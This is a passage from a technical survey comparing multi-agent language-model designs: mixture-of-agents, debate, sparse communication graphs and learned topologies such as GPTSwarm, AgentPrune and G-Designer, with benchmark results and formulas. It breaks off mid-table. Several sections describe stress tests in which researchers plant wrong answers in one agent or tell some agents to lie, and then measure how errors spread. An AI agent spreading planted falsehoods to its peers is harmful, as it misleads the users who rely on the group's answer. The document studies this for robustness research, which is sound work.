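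Poor drafts can also make the final answer worse. Yun and colleagues tested the design with six small models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, five of them specialists in code, mathematics, medicine, finance or law. The mixture tied with the general-purpose model on one of six benchmarks and scored 0.3 to 5.3 points lower on the other five. On an anatomy question they examined, wrong answers from models with unrelated specialities led the final reply away from the correct option. Yun and colleagues were promoting a competing method, but they include James Zou, who co-wrote the original mixture-of-agents paper, so a careless baseline is less likely. Specialists working far outside their field are an extreme case of weak proposers. Poor drafts may also do less harm on open-ended requests, because a mediocre essay can still contain a usable paragraph, while a wrong multiple-choice answer contains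 nothing usable.

### A mixture without a gate

The name alludes to mixture-of-experts, an older technique for building a single neural network. A mixture-of-experts layer contains several sub-networks, the experts, and a gate that decides how much each one counts for a given input:

yᵢ = Σⱼ Gᵢ,ⱼ(xᵢ) Eᵢ,ⱼ(xᵢ) + xᵢ

Eᵢ,ⱼ is the output of expert j in layer i, and Gᵢ,ⱼ is the weight the gate gives it. All of these are numbers inside the network, and the gate and the experts are trained together. If the gate gives two of eight experts weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and the rest zero, only those two need to run.

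Mixture-of-agents replaces the experts in a mixture-of-experts model with complete language models, which pass text to each other instead of numbers. It has no gate, so every model runs on every question, and any selection happens when the aggregator combines the drafts. Wang, Wang and colleagues describe this as giving one language model the jobs of both gate and expert.

A gate saves computation by skipping experts, whereas in mixture-of-agents, as in debate, ignoring a bad draft saves none. But an aggregator works from the models' answers, so it can detect when a usually reliable model has made a mistake on this question, while a gate has to predict from the input which experts are likely to be useful. Wang, Wang and colleagues mention that a system could choose which models to run, and later adaptive versions such as SMoA reduce what passes between layers.

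The last term of each equation also differs. Mixture-of-experts adds xᵢ, the layer's own input, so information from earlier layers carries forward even if the experts don't use it. Mixture-of-agents adds x₁, which contains the question but none of the earlier drafts, so a good idea in a draft must be kept in every later merge to reach the final answer.

### The same arrows as a full debate

The formula for debate in *Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling* (2025) is almost the layer equation in other symbols. After the first round, agent j writes

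oⱼ,ₜ = p(q, Oₜ₋₁, Iⱼ)

where p is the model, q the question, Oₜ₋₁ the set of all answers from the previous round and Iⱼ the agent's instructions. If rounds are renamed layers and Iⱼ is the merging prompt, this describes a middle layer of mixture-of-agents.

Counting arrows in the unrolled graph gives the same result. In a two-round debate among four agents, each agent keeps its own first answer and reads the other three before the second round, which makes 16 arrows. Four more lead to a judge that reads the final answers. A three-layer mixture with four proposers has an identical graph, with 16 arrows from the first layer to the second and four from the second to the aggregator. Yun and colleagues similarly prove that their graph method becomes mixture-of-agents when it uses every agent, connects each to all the others and to itself, gives every connection a weight of 1, repeats the question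 at each layer and ends by combining all the responses.

The match is exact if debaters see only the previous round. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), for example, each debater receives the question, its own last response and everyone else's. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), each agent also keeps its full dialogue history. This adds arrows that mixture-of-agents doesn't have, from the agent's own earlier rounds.

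The two designs differ in matters that the arrows leave out:

| | Full debate | Mixture-of-agents |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides at the end | usually a vote or a judge | one model, which writes the reply |
| Who writes in the next layer | the same agents | any models, with no record of who wrote what |
| Instruction | update your answer | merge these drafts |
| Underlying models | usually copies of one | usually several |

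How the system reaches its final answer probably matters most. If three of four debaters finish with the right answer, a majority vote always returns it, while an aggregator reading the same four answers can still get the question wrong. But the aggregator can also recover a correct answer that only one model found, which a majority vote can't do.

Three comparisons put debate and mixture-of-agents side by side, and mixture-of-agents does better in most of the tests:

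- Wang, Wang and colleagues adapted two debate methods to AlpacaEval at roughly equal cost. With one round of aggregation, mixture-of-agents scored 61.3% and the debates 53.5% and 47.6%. A second round raised mixture-of-agents to 65.7%, while one debate fell to 50.6% and the other hardly moved. The debate methods were meant for short, definite answers, so this was unfamiliar ground for them.
- Yun and colleagues gave both designs the same six small models. Mixture-of-agents won on five of six benchmarks. Debate won on MATH, by 69.6% to 65.8%. The widest gap was on HumanEval, at 76.2% to 40.2%, perhaps because programs are so hard to vote on.
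- Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*, used o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3 on five sets of mathematics and physics problems. Mixture-of-agents averaged 57.3%, debate 52.7% and the best single model 48.8%. With a different trio on three tests of knowledge and logic, the averages were 71.2%, 70.2% and 65.9%.

None of these experiments varies one factor at a time, so they can't show whether the final writer, the merging prompt or something else caused the gaps. But the gaps are hard to attribute to which agents read which outputs, since the connections between full layers are the same in both designs.

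### What one-way flow rules out

Critics often object that mixture-of-agents sends information in one direction only. Pappu, Zou and colleagues write that its structure gives agents no way to "challenge and repair one another's reasoning" through back-and-forth discussion. In a debate, the agent that made a claim can read objections to it in the next round, even though the unrolled debate has a matching graph in which every arrow also points forward.

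Suppose one draft of the treasure-chest problem guesses that there are 40 rubies. In a debate, another agent can ask where the 40 came from, and the agent that guessed will read the question and can answer it or withdraw the guess. In mixture-of-agents, an aggregator's question would go to the next layer, where the models are instructed to merge the responses they receive and have no record of making the guess, even if one of them did. If the aggregator is the final one, its question goes to the user. No model checks the final reply, so a mistake made in the last step goes uncorrected.

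Pappu and colleagues give the example of a GPQA question about how many products form when a bromobenzene molecule with one heavy hydrogen atom reacts with sodium amide. The correct answer is three, but all three drafts were wrong. The aggregator confused two reaction routes, counted two products that keep the heavy atom and missed the one that loses it. The design gave the proposers no way to point this out. When they instead had the models check specific claims in one another's reasoning and acknowledge corrections, the group reached the right answer after starting with three wrong ones.

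However, ordinary debate failed on the same question in a way that mixture-of-agents partly prevents. GPT-4.1 started with the correct answer but switched to the wrong one after reading the other two agents' faulty reasoning, which made the wrong answer unanimous. In a two-layer mixture, the proposers don't read each other's drafts, so a correct draft at least reaches the aggregator unchanged, though each extra layer weakens this protection.

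Yun and colleagues tried to measure how much a return path improves accuracy. In their method, the agents that their peers rank highest send responses to lower-ranked agents, which revise their own responses and send them back. Removing the return step lowered accuracy slightly, from 54.8% to 53.7% on MMLU-Pro and from 40.0% to 38.0% on GPQA. With 2,100 MMLU-Pro questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.1 points, as large as the drop. Removing the step also removes a round of rewriting, so part of any loss may come from less computation.

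One-way flow matters more when the final model takes actions as well as writing text. Nous Research's *Mixture of Agents*, the documentation for a feature of its Hermes agent, describes a setup in which several reference models give advice and the aggregator then carries out the user's request through a series of tool calls. By default, the reference models advise once per user turn. If a tool call returns something that makes their advice obsolete, the aggregator gets no new advice until the user's next message.

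## The case for fixed but sparse connections

In a fully connected debate or mixture-of-agents system, every agent reads every response from the previous round or layer. A designer can keep the connections fixed but remove most of them, so that each agent reads only two or three others. Advocates of sparse graphs argue that this uses fewer tokens and gives answers at least as good. The reduction in tokens is easy to show, but the evidence on accuracy is weaker.

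The argument for sparse connections is older than language models. As *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) recounts, Lazer and Friedman used simulations to argue that less connected groups keep a wider range of ideas and can therefore do better on complex problems. Barkoczi and Galesic later showed that the result depends on how group members learn from one another.

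### Six agents at four densities

Li, Du and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic test of sparse connections with language models in *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology*. Six agents debated for five rounds and then voted. All connections ran both ways. Every agent in a graph had the same number of neighbours, either five, four, three or two, which gave densities of 1, 4/5, 3/5 and 2/5. The sparsest graph was a ring.

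Most of the randomness in a debate comes from the first round, so Li and colleagues generated one set of first answers and reused it for every graph. This way, no graph could score higher just because its first answers happened to be better. For the mathematics tests, they also lowered the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. GPT-3.5 answered 100 questions in each test.

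| Method | MATH (%) | Input saved | GSM8K (%) | Input saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of six | 60.0 | – | 80.0 | – |
| Debate, density 1 | 64.0 ± 1.4 | – | 84.5 ± 1.5 | – |
| Debate, density 4/5 | 67.5 ± 2.0 | 14.6% | 83.5 ± 0.5 | 12.7% |
| Debate, density 3/5 | 63.0 ± 1.8 | 29.2% | 86.5 ± 1.5 | 29.1% |
| Debate, density 2/5 | 66.0 ± 2.3 | 41.5% | 84.5 ± 0.8 | 43.6% |

"MATH" here means a single sub-task, on linear equations with one unknown, so these scores can't be compared with MATH results elsewhere.

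The best density was 4/5 on one test and 3/5 on the other, and each scored below the full graph on the other test. With 100 questions, a score of 65% has a standard error of about 4.8 points. The error margins in the table are smaller, probably because they cover only the variation when the later rounds start from the same first answers. Using the same questions for every graph removes some of the remaining error, but a gap of 3.5 points could still be due to chance.

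Consistency across tests is better evidence. Li and colleagues also tried arithmetic, chess moves and MathVista, a set of mathematics problems with images. Two further tests asked which of two dialogues human raters had preferred, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and both GPT-3.5 and the small open model Mistral 7B took these. That makes nine comparisons with the full graph at each density:

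| Density | Better than full | Equal | Worse than full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/5 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| 3/5 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 2/5 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

The ring beat the full graph in eight comparisons and tied in the other. Its advantage was at most 2 points, but this record makes it unlikely that the ring harms accuracy on tasks like these. The 3/5 density did poorly, although it lies between two densities that did well. The theory of sparse debate doesn't predict such a dip, so differences of about a point between densities are probably noise. The results support cutting connections to save money, but they don't identify a best density.

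Li and colleagues also checked whether debate scored higher only because it collects more answers. Six agents write 30 answers over five rounds, so for the two preference tests the researchers took a vote of 30 independent answers from GPT-3.5. The vote scored 56.0% on helpfulness and 66.0% on harmlessness, compared with 58.5% and 67.5% for the full debate. They didn't run this check on the mathematics tests, where debate's lead over a vote of six answers was larger.

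### What a ring of six saves

In each exchange, six agents read 30 messages on the full graph and 12 on the ring, a reduction of 60%. The measured saving on the two mathematics tests was only 41.5% and 43.6%, because every prompt also contains the system instructions, the question and the formatting rules, however many neighbours an agent has, and the first round has no messages to remove.

A rough formula accounts for the figures. Suppose an answer is m tokens long and the fixed text in each prompt is F tokens. Over five rounds, an agent with k neighbours reads 5F + 4km tokens. Going from five neighbours to two then gives

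saving = 12m / (5F + 20m)

With no fixed text, the saving would be 60%. It falls to 41.5% if F is about 1.8m and 43.6% if F is about 1.5m. These values are plausible, because Li and colleagues limited answers to 100 words, and their instructions plus a typical school mathematics question run to roughly 160 words. With F = 1.8m, the formula also gives savings of about 14% and 28% at the two middle densities, close to the measured ones. On MathVista, where the agents had to process the image in every round, the ring saved 33.1% of the input, or 40.6% excluding images.

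These percentages cover only input tokens. Agents on a ring write as many answers as agents on a full graph, so the saving on total cost is smaller. With F = 1.8m, it is about 35% if input and output tokens cost the same, and about 27% if output tokens cost three times as much. The percentage would be lower still for a model that reasons at length before giving a short answer.

### Wrong references and slow agreement

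Li and colleagues offer two explanations for why agents that read less do as well or better, the first of which concerns wrong answers. They define Q(n, p) as the probability that an agent answers correctly after reading n reference solutions, of which a share p are correct. They constructed sets of two to five reference solutions and estimated Q with 100 runs on each of three GSM8K questions. Reading more solutions helped when most of them were right, but made a correct answer much less likely when most were wrong.

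A simple calculation produces the same pattern. It assumes that a question has two possible answers, that each agent is independently right with probability 0.7, and that each agent then adopts the majority view among the answers it can see, including its own. An agent on the ring sees three answers and is then right 78% of the time. An agent on the full graph sees six and, with ties broken at random, is right 84% of the time. If the initial probability is only 0.3, the figures fall to 22% and 16%. Extra messages thus amplify whatever the group already tends to believe. On questions with many possible wrong answers, the mistakes may scatter, and extra messages can then help even when each agent is initially right somewhat less than half the time.

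On a benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions, these effects would partly cancel out, which could explain why accuracy hardly changed in the density tests. But three questions are a very small sample, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that sparsity should help.

Li and colleagues' second explanation is that sparser groups discuss more deeply. They count the "effective" rounds of a debate, meaning those before all agents hold the same answer, since agents rarely change their minds after that. Sparser groups had more effective rounds, which they interpret as deeper discussion. But a sparse group would take longer to agree even if its discussion were no deeper, because answers take longer to spread. On a two-way ring of six agents, an answer needs three exchanges to reach the agent on the opposite side, compared with one when all agents are directly connected.

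In another experiment, agents that agreed faster also answered more accurately. *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Han, Tan and colleagues, 2026) had seven agents judge 448 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had rated true or false. Each agent had between two and six neighbours, and discussion continued until all agreed or ten rounds had passed. Most versions of the experiment combined the agents' judgements with a formula, but in one version agents relied only on what their neighbours wrote. In that version, increasing the number of neighbours from two to six got GPT-4o agents to agree in 5.0 rounds instead of 6.9 and raised their accuracy from 71% to 76%. Accuracy also rose by five percentage points for both GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.3.

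This fits the first explanation better than the second. The groups were right on about seven claims in ten, and with two possible answers, reading more of the other agents' answers should help at that level of accuracy. Han and colleagues still warn that dense groups are more likely to become confidently wrong when the early majority is mistaken.

The token counts reported by Han and colleagues also weaken the argument that sparse connections save tokens. GPT-4o used about as many tokens with two neighbours per agent (9,900) as with six (9,800), because the sparse groups needed more rounds. The counts may omit some of the extra reading agents do when they have more neighbours, since Han and colleagues describe them as covering the agents' outputs. Even so, a sparse graph saves less when the debate stops at agreement than when it always runs for five rounds, as in the experiments of Li and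 colleagues.

### Random connections and a stronger hub

The exact pattern of connections may matter little when all the agents use the same model. In an appendix, Li and colleagues replaced the fixed graphs with a random rule, under which an agent sees each answer from the previous round with probability D. The full graph scored 84.5% on GSM8K, and the random rule scored 84.5% at D = 4/5, 83.5% at 3/5 and 84.0% at 2/5. At 2/5, the rule reduced the input by 47.1%. It also works for any number of agents, whereas a graph that gives every agent the same number of neighbours may not exist at a given density. Wang and colleagues have since tested random peers more thoroughly.

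A designer can also mix the two approaches. *Rethinking Multi-Agent Intelligence Through the Lens of Small-World Networks* (2025) rewires a few connections of a ring into long-distance shortcuts and then keeps the graph fixed. This made agreement steadier and added little overhead, and accuracy was almost identical to the best alternatives.

The pattern of connections matters more when one agent is better than the rest. Li and colleagues connected five Mistral 7B agents and one GPT-3.5 agent in a star and gave them the harmlessness test. The group scored 67.0% with GPT-3.5 as the hub and 65.8% with it at the edge, compared with 64.0% for a vote. GPT-3.5's answer reached every other agent in one exchange from the hub, but from the edge it had to pass through the Mistral agent at the hub to reach the others, which took an extra round and could distort it.

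Li and colleagues averaged accuracy over all the debate rounds, which favours the hub position because a graph that spreads a good answer sooner scores higher even if both graphs end with the same accuracy. The designer also has to know which model is stronger, which can depend on the task. When each model judged alone, GPT-3.5 scored higher than Mistral on harmlessness (66.0% to 58.2%) but lower on helpfulness (56.5% to 60.8%).

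Sparse graphs generally lose information when it passes through intermediaries. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *MOC* that agents who read only their direct neighbours receive everything from further away as paraphrase, and omissions build up with each step. Their method restores some of the missing connections by letting an agent also read the original text from agents two steps back. To limit the added text, a small model merges messages that repeat each other. This improved results on HumanEval by 3.68% for Qwen2.5-32B.

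### Planting right and wrong answers

A sparse graph blocks both good and bad messages, and accuracy scores can't separate the two effects. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured them separately in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* by changing one agent's output and checking whether the group's final answer changed. Six GPT-3.5 agents with different roles answered MMLU questions. For each graph, the researchers collected 500 questions that the group had answered correctly and 500 that it had got wrong.

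On the solved questions, the researchers changed one agent's instructions so that it gave a wrong answer. They removed connections at random from the full graph until only a chain was left. On the failed questions, they gave one agent the correct answer, started with the chain and added connections.

Their first measure applies to a single agent. The Counterfactual Agent Propagation Effect, CAPEᵢ(G, q), is 1 if forcing agent i's output on question q changes whether the group using graph G gets the question right, and 0 if it doesn't. The second measure, the Total Counterfactual Topology Effect, combines the agents into one figure for the graph:

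TCTE(G, q) = (1/N) Σᵢ CAPEᵢ(G, q) / √dᵢ

N is the number of agents and dᵢ is the number of connections agent i has. A high value means that errors spread easily on solved questions and that insights spread easily on failed questions.

Removing connections blocks both errors and insights. Errors spread most on the full graph and up to 19% less on the chain, while insights spread least on the chain and 10.5% more on the full graph. Accuracy was highest at moderate density, where Shen and colleagues conclude that the graph stops enough errors while still letting insights through.

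Dividing by √dᵢ makes these effects look smaller than they are. If forcing any one of the six agents always changed the result, the full graph, with five connections per agent, would get a TCTE of 0.45. The chain would get 0.80, because its agents have only one or two connections each. If the reported effects are relative changes and all agents are about equally influential, a planted answer is roughly twice as likely to change the outcome on the full graph as on the chain, whether it is an error or an insight. By this estimate the two effects are nearly equal in size, so the 19% and 10.5% aren't good evidence that density spreads errors more readily than insights.

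Shen and colleagues also use "full" for a sparser graph than Li and colleagues do. In Shen's setup, agents take turns within a round, so six agents have at most 15 of the 30 possible one-way connections, and a chain has five. Li's sparsest graph, a two-way ring, has 12. "Moderate" density in Shen's paper is therefore about as sparse as Li's ring, or sparser.

Taking turns may also make dense graphs more fragile, since an early mistake can influence every later answer. Accuracy figures from the same paper are consistent with this. On 1,000 MMLU questions, GPT-3.5 agents in a chain scored 63.3%, 64.6% and 65.1% with five, seven and nine agents, while the full turn-taking graph scored 61.8%, 62.2% and 62.7%. With nine agents, the full graph also cost about twice as much as the chain ($31.67 against $15.38).

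But in a comparison of fixed designs using GPT-4o, the same kind of full graph had the lowest average score over six benchmarks, 82.2%. LLM-Debate, a full graph whose agents answer simultaneously, had the highest, 87.5%. A chain averaged 84.5% and a random graph 85.3%. The best and worst designs both gave agents as much to read as their format allowed, so these averages don't show that density itself is harmful.

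The planted answers also tested graphs produced by AgentPrune and AgentDropout, two methods that learn which connections to remove. These graphs were no better than random graphs of moderate density at balancing errors against insights, so a learned graph's gains may come simply from having fewer connections. But with GPT-4o, the two methods averaged 88.1% and 88.5%, about three points above the random graph, so they may improve accuracy in ways that planting a single answer doesn't detect.

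### How many neighbours are enough?

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, put the trade-off into mathematical form. Agents need enough neighbours for a majority of independent answers to reach a target accuracy, which sets a minimum, k*. They also need few enough that a single false claim doesn't keep multiplying. For a graph in which everyone has k neighbours, both conditions hold when

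k* ≤ k < 1/(aτ)

Here a is the chance that an agent adopts a false claim after receiving it, and τ is the average number of times a mistaken agent passes the claim along each connection before being corrected.

Their example has 32 agents, each right 65% of the time, and a target of 90%. Reaching that target requires each agent to have at least 16 neighbours. With τ = 0.12 and a = 1/3, an agent must also have fewer than 25, so any number from 16 to 24 works. If a doubles to 2/3, the limit falls to 12.5 and no number of neighbours meets both conditions.

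The upper limit assumes that each extra connection carries as much as the existing ones. Niu and colleagues show that if each agent instead had a fixed amount of communication to divide among its readers, the density of connections would not affect whether a new error starts to multiply. The first assumption fits debate systems better because they paste whole answers into every reader's prompt.

Niu and colleagues also planted a false claim among six copies of the model grok-4.3, on graphs with the same densities as three of those used by Li and colleagues. When the claim reached two, four and five neighbours, an average of 0.67, 1.33 and 1.67 of them adopted it, a third in each case. The prompts listed a reliability score for each source, and the model followed the scores in all 420 decisions. The experiment therefore confirms that adoptions rise in proportion to the number of neighbours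 exposed, but it gives no estimate of how often the model normally accepts false claims and no evidence that a middle density is best.

Some tasks have no upper limit on useful connections. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search*, study searches in which agents test hypotheses and share the results. When the shared results are true, more neighbours can only help to eliminate wrong ideas, and the question is how many are needed. If one failed test can rule out candidates throughout the search, the critical number is about

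2L ln b / (mT)

where L is the number of possible component hypotheses, b the number of new candidates that each surviving one produces, m the number of tests per agent per round and T the number of rounds. With b = 2 and m = 1, a small test case with 16 hypotheses and four rounds needs about six neighbours. A fault-finding task in aircraft software, with 46 hypotheses and six rounds, needs about eleven. When agents are guessing a password, a wrong guess reveals nothing about the other possibilities, so the critical number is zero. Groups of 40 rule-based agents matched the predictions closely. Groups of language models matched them less well, partly because some agents didn't share their results.

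The case for sparse connections is seriously limited because the best density depends on how often the agents are right, how readily they adopt one another's mistakes and the type of task, and a designer usually doesn't know these things in advance. Testing several densities on sample questions can show which works best on average for a benchmark, but that density may not suit every question, since a single benchmark includes some that nearly every agent gets right and others that nearly every agent gets wrong. Li and colleagues say they have no definitive method for finding the best graph. Shen and colleagues recommend many connections around accurate agents and few around error-prone ones, but admit that it is hard to tell which agents are accurate before they answer. Their method, EIB-Learner, is designed to predict this from the question and the agents' roles, so it doesn't use one fixed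 graph for every question.

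## The case for designing the graph for each task

Some researchers train software to choose the connections between agents, once for a type of task or separately for each question. They argue that a dense graph wastes messages on easy questions but hard questions need those messages, so no single graph suits both.

*G-Designer* illustrates this with four GPT-4 agents on two MMLU subjects. On high-school biology, a chain did about as well as GPTSwarm, an earlier system that learns its connections, but used about 500 tokens instead of 7,800. On college mathematics, GPTSwarm scored 8.75% higher than the chain. However, GPTSwarm also tuned the agents' prompts, so its lead in mathematics may not come entirely from its connections.

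The argument is mainly about reducing communication between agents. Suppose that half the questions are easy, and that four agents get 95% of them right on either a chain (3 one-way connections) or a full graph (12). On the hard half, the chain gets 60% right and the full graph 70%. Using the full graph for every question gives 82.5% accuracy. Software that always chose the chain for easy questions and the full graph for hard ones would also reach 82.5%, but with an average of 7.5 connections. If it misjudged one in five questions of each kind, accuracy would fall to 81.5%. Choosing a graph per question can be more accurate than the best fixed graph only if agents do better on some questions with fewer connections, for example because most agents start out wrong.

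*G-Designer* expresses the goal as a formula. For a question Q, the best graph G minimises

−u(G(Q)) + β₁‖G‖ + β₂|Ĝ(Q̂) − G(Q)|

The term u scores the answer, ‖G‖ measures how much computation and communication are used, and the last term measures how much the output changes under an attack. The two β values set the weight given to resource use and robustness. None of the three methods described next includes a token count in its training objective, so they can reduce token use only indirectly.

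### GPTSwarm: a probability for every connection

*GPTSwarm* (Zhuge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) treats each agent as a small graph of operations, such as a model call or a web search, and learns which operations in different agents to connect. Even six simple agents and a final vote have 36 possible connections, which make about 69 billion graphs, too many to try them all.

GPTSwarm instead gives each possible connection i a probability θᵢ and looks for the probabilities that maximise E[u(G)], the expected score of a graph drawn from them. To draw a graph, the system goes through the connections in turn, skips any that would close a loop and includes each of the others with its own probability. It then runs the agents on a training question, scores the result and updates the probabilities with REINFORCE, a 1992 method for learning from rewards:

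θ ← θ + (α/M) Σₖ u(Gₖ) ∇ log p(Gₖ)

M is the number of graphs drawn per step, α is the learning rate and p(Gₖ) is the probability of drawing graph Gₖ. For a single connection, the gradient term is 1/θ if the graph contains it and −1/(1 − θ) if it doesn't. A high score therefore makes the system more likely to repeat its choice about that connection, but the language models don't change.

In their crossword experiment, Zhuge and colleagues start every probability at 0.1, set α to 0.4, draw 20 graphs per step and subtract 0.4 from each score. Suppose that 2 of the 20 graphs contain a connection from agent A to agent B. Those two fill in 80% of the words correctly, and the other 18 fill in 50%. After the subtraction, the scores are 0.4 and 0.1, so the change in the probability is

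(0.4/20) × (2 × 0.4/0.1 − 18 × 0.1/0.9) = 0.02 × (8 − 2) = 0.12

The probability rises from 0.10 to 0.22. (The real system uses an optimiser called Adam, which rescales each step, so its numbers would differ.)

The probability can also change by chance. Suppose the connection makes no difference, every graph fills in 50% of the words, and 4 of the 20 graphs happen to contain the connection. Its probability still rises, to about 0.14. Without the subtraction of 0.4, it would rise to 0.32. In other steps, fewer than two graphs will contain the connection and its probability will fall. These errors tend to cancel out, but they make training noisy.

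The crossword system connected three agents, each using a different published method of prompting GPT-3.5. Ten training steps, or 200 runs, raised the share of correct words from 46.5% to 57.5%. Random graphs with the same average number of connections, about 33, scored 51.0%. The 6.5-point gap between learned and random graphs is about one standard error, so it is weak evidence that the learned pattern matters. Training and testing also used the same 20 puzzles.

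The evidence that communication between agents helped is stronger for crosswords. Taking the best of the three agents' separate solutions gave only 32.0%, although connected agents also generate more candidate solutions, which may explain part of the difference. On MMLU, seven agents with roles such as botanist and pilot beat a single agent by 2.1 points, with a margin of error of 1.1 points.

In another MMLU test, three of the six agents were told to lie. Training the graph took 800 runs, and training and answering together cost $7.14, compared with $32.80 for a debate. This test unusually favours a learned graph, because cutting off the liars both saves money and improves accuracy. On GSM8K, *G-Designer* reports that GPTSwarm used 14 million tokens including training, while a fixed full graph used 9.8 million.

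GPTSwarm's learning is limited. According to *Rethinking the Evaluation of Efficiency Methods for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the released code starts each connection at 0.5, scores answers as right or wrong, and never removes an agent or a connection between rounds. *Multi-Agent Design* (2025), which promotes a rival method that also tunes prompts, found that GPTSwarm's training thinned out a full graph more than it improved the answers.

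*Generalizing Test-time Compute-optimal Scaling as an Optimizable Graph* (2025) extends the same technique to the choice of role and model at each position. It adds probabilities for both and searches for the best combination within a fixed budget. A language model proposes the changes, using written feedback instead of a numerical gradient.

### AgentPrune: cuts within and between rounds

AgentPrune starts from a graph that the designer supplies and learns which connections to delete. Unlike GPTSwarm, it covers connections between rounds as well as those inside a round:

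1. The method gives each connection a weight. The weights form two tables, one for connections within a round and one for connections between rounds.
2. It draws graphs according to the weights, runs the agents, scores their answers and updates the weights with REINFORCE.
3. It deletes a set percentage of the connections once, starting with the lowest weights.
4. The agents use the remaining graph for the rest of the work.

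Zhang and colleagues maximise the expected score minus the rank of each table, while keeping the tables close to the starting graph. A table's rank is the number of independent patterns among its rows. If every agent reads the same hub, the rows are identical and the rank is 1. In a one-way ring of five agents, each agent reads a different one, so the rank is 5.

Minimising rank directly takes too much computation, so the method minimises the nuclear norm, the sum of the table's singular values. With five agents and all weights equal to 1, the nuclear norm is 8 for a full graph, 5 for a one-way ring and 2 for a hub whose output the other four agents read. The penalty therefore favours hubs over rings of similar size, and the deletion step removes most of the connections. Leaving out the penalty changed accuracy by at most slightly more than one percentage point on each of six benchmarks.

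For a benchmark of many short questions, Zhang and colleagues train on only 5 or 10 questions. Five fully connected agents have about 30 weights to learn, so each weight is learned from very little evidence. For a long job such as writing a large program, the method can train during the first one or two rounds and then cut connections, but this requires a way to score unfinished work, such as running tests.

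The clearest results come from adding AgentPrune to existing systems of five GPT-4 agents. One of these, built with the AutoGen framework, has a manager that directs agents such as an engineer and a critic.

| System and benchmark | Accuracy before and after (%) | Change in input tokens | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, MMLU | 82.1 → 82.8 | −28% | −19% |
| AutoGen, HumanEval | 85.4 → 86.7 | −36% | −17% |
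| GPTSwarm, MMLU | 84.0 → 83.1 | −68% | −52% |
| GPTSwarm, HumanEval | 84.5 → 85.0 | −73% | −48% |

Accuracy hardly changed, while token use fell substantially. GPTSwarm's token counts appear to include its training, so some of its larger reduction may come from using fewer tokens in training.

The graphs that remain after pruning look sensible, though a human designer might have drawn much the same ones without training the graph. On MMLU, the agent with the role of critic kept many incoming connections, and the "knowledge expert" kept many outgoing ones. On GSM8K, two agents shared the role of maths solver, but one produced an early solution while the other read all the other agents' output and answered last.

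AgentPrune has to beat a random cut of the same size, which is a harder test because random cuts can also raise accuracy. In their own pilot experiment with four GPT-3.5 agents, Zhang and colleagues found that removing 10% to 30% of connections at random raised MMLU accuracy by up to 2.83%. In the planted-answer tests by Shen and colleagues, neither AgentPrune nor AgentDropout, which can also delete whole agents, beat random cuts of the same size.

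### G-Designer: a graph for each question

GPTSwarm and AgentPrune learn one set of connection weights for a whole benchmark, so a biology question and a mathematics question get the same treatment. G-Designer trains a small neural network that takes in the question and produces a graph for it:

1. A text encoder turns the description of each agent's model, role and tools into a list of 384 numbers. It does the same for the question.
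2. The system arranges the agents in a simple starting graph, a chain in the experiments, and adds an extra point for the question, which it connects to every agent in both directions.
3. A graph neural network mixes each point's numbers with those of its neighbours. Each agent's numbers then reflect the question as well as its role.
4. A decoder looks at each pair of agents together with the question and decides whether to connect them.
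5. A refinement step simplifies the resulting graph while keeping it close to both the decoder's sketch and the starting chain.
6. The agents work on the question for three rounds, and a summarizer writes the answer.

In step 4, the decoder calculates a number wᵢⱼ for the connection from agent i to agent j and then computes

Sᵢⱼ = sigmoid((log ε − log(1 − ε) + wᵢⱼ) / τ)

where ε is a random number between 0 and 1. The sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The setting τ is only 0.01, so Sᵢⱼ nearly always comes out close to 0 or 1. A connection with wᵢⱼ = 0 has an even chance of being close to 1, and one with wᵢⱼ = 2 has a chance of 88%.

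Training adjusts only the weights of the encoder and decoder networks, again using REINFORCE, with 40 or 80 training questions per benchmark. It maximises the expected score, with one penalty for deviating from the sketch and the chain and another on the nuclear norm, as in AgentPrune.

In *G-Designer*'s examples, harder programming exercises got more elaborate graphs. For an exercise on finding the length of a string, the method kept only two of five agents, an algorithm designer and a programmer.

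An experiment that removed the question's node from the network gives better evidence that the question matters. Accuracy fell from 95.0% to 90.3% on GSM8K and from 84.5% to 81.3% on MMLU. The GSM8K drop is far too large to be chance, since that test has 1,319 questions, but the MMLU test has only 153, so its drop is about five questions. Information about the agents could also flow through the removed node, so some of the loss in accuracy may have nothing to do with the question.

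The token savings depend on the size of the group. With GPT-3.5 on MMLU:

| Agents | Graph | Accuracy (%) | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Chain | 70.6 | 0.35 million |
| 5 | Full | 71.9 | 0.55 million |
| 5 | G-Designer | 73.2 | 0.45 million |
| 20 | Chain | 72.0 | 1.38 million |
| 20 | Full | 72.5 | 5.65 million |
| 20 | G-Designer | 77.8 | 1.85 million |

With five agents, G-Designer answers two more of the 153 questions correctly than the full graph does. With 20 agents, it answers eight more and uses a third as many tokens. The chain uses fewer tokens than G-Designer in both cases.

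On GSM8K, G-Designer used 8.2 million tokens to answer the questions and 0.27 million for training, 13% less in total than the full graph's 9.8 million. The training figure looks low. At about 6,200 tokens per question, 0.27 million tokens would cover 43 runs, about enough for 40 training questions with one graph each, but the stated number of sampled graphs is ten. If that means ten per question, training would take about 2.5 million tokens, and G-Designer would use more in total than the full graph on this benchmark.

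### Does each question need its own graph?

*G-Designer* and the AgentPrune paper report identical scores for the fixed graphs, so their results can reasonably be compared. All the systems use five GPT-4 agents. The average also covers three other sets of mathematics problems.

| Method | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) | HumanEval (%) | Average of six (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
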